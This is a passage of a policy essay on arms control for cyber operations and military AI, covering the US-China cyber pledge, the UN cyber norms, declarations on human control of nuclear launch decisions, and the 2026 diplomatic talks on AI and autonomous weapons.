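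Deterrence may explain the pattern better than the promise. By 2015 the indictments had shown that Washington could identify individual hackers, and sanctions would have been expensive for China. By late 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, so China was already suffering some of the economic harm that sanctions would have caused and had less to lose. This is a guess about motives, but it fits both the decline and the partial return.

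The pledge is also limited evidence about nuclear command systems. The United States had weeks or months to investigate a theft, and it had punishments available that would not start a war. A government that finds hostile code in its warning network during a conventional war would probably have neither.

### Eleven voluntary norms

In July 2015, two months before the US-China pledge, a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. All UN members later endorsed them through the General Assembly. Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks international law and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure. The norms are voluntary, and none specifically mentions nuclear command systems.

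The norms are also vague where governments wanted to remain free to act. Benincasa points out that the norm on reporting software flaws sets no deadlines and does not cover flaws that a government keeps for spying. The next group of experts failed to agree on anything in 2017, after China and Russia rejected references to self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war. A larger forum reached consensus in 2021, and a permanent UN mechanism was due to begin work in 2026.

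The norm on infrastructure faced a serious challenge within six months. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat disconnected internet users there and across Europe. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia about ten weeks later, in May. That was soon enough for a diplomatic protest, but it would be too late for a leader deciding whether a failed satellite link means a nuclear attack.

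Bahney and colleagues add that, unlike the naval agreement, the UN norms do not seem to have curtailed Russia's influence operations. The norms mainly cover damage to networks and infrastructure rather than propaganda, so the attacks on Ukraine are a fairer test. They show that a determined state will break the norms in a conflict it cares about, though they can't show how many attacks other states decided against.

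The norms lacked the features that helped at sea. There was no annual meeting where two military services reviewed specific incidents, and victims and attackers often disagreed about who had done what.

### Promises about AI and nuclear weapons

Agreements on military AI are newer and mostly weaker. In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The first version called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had removed this clause by the time other states began endorsing the declaration that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

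The lost clause mattered because the word "informing" would have extended it to the decision aids that worry Klare, as well as the launch order itself. Under the version that states endorsed, they should train their personnel against automation bias and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI. These are sensible measures, but a rival cannot see whether a government has carried them out, and an endorsing state does not have to report that it has.

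In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and, according to the White House account, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such statement the two countries' leaders had made together, and it covers only the final decision.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) calls the summit promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions "low-hanging fruit", since few leaders would want to give those decisions to a computer anyway. He doubts that even this promise would hold in every case. Once a full nuclear war had begun, a government trying to destroy the enemy's remaining missiles might see some logic in letting AI choose when to fire, and would be unlikely to let an old summit statement stop it.

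Ford is more concerned about conventional war, where a human can be formally in charge but have almost no time to think. He cites a report that an operator using Project Maven, an American targeting system, can approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Ford says he can't judge from outside whether the operators are rubber-stamping the software's choices or doing better work, and a foreign government would be in the same position. He thinks AI advice could even help in nuclear decisions, by giving a president more options than a prepared list does. A government that agrees with him will not want to promise to give up AI decision aids.

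At the end of 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia, which hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it. The vote is therefore better evidence of what states without nuclear weapons want than of how the nuclear powers will act.

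None of these statements can yet be shown to have changed a government's behaviour. No state is publicly known to have been about to automate its launch decisions and then stopped. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, notes that the principle of keeping a human in the loop still has no agreed definitions and no way to hold anyone to account, and that the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks about how each will apply it.

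### The talks of 2026

Meetings in the year New START expired produced few commitments. In May the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their five-yearly review conference without agreeing on a final document, even though, according to Perry World House, the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the conference also did not address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

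Perry World House is more hopeful about AI than about traditional nuclear treaties. Armed forces take years to work a new tool into their training and routines, so an agreement has to keep up with how fast they can absorb AI, rather than how fast companies improve it. This is a good reason not to wait for the technology to settle down, even though diplomats often worry that AI will change too fast for any agreement. The argument is weaker for software updates, which can change what an existing weapon does overnight.

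The United States and China have made more progress with each other than through the UN. After a summit in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported that month. This resembles the arrangement that worked for the two Cold War navies, but those navies had written rules for judging what counted as an incident, and the United States and China have not yet agreed on any for military AI. A channel can still be useful without such rules, at least for explaining a malfunction before the other side responds.

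Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

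If Bessent's account is right, the promise is much wider than the one Biden and Xi made, because it covers all military decisions, not only nuclear ones. It may also be weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. It is debatable, for example, whether an operator who approves a target every 45 seconds is in control. Without a text, neither government can accuse the other of breaking the promise, and a later administration could deny that it exists.

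On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to write them. The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

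Even a binding agreement might do little to prevent nuclear escalation. Diplomacy on autonomous weapons has mostly focused on protecting civilians, as Klare complained in 2020. A drone swarm that destroyed three early-warning radars without harming civilians could comply with rules written for that purpose.
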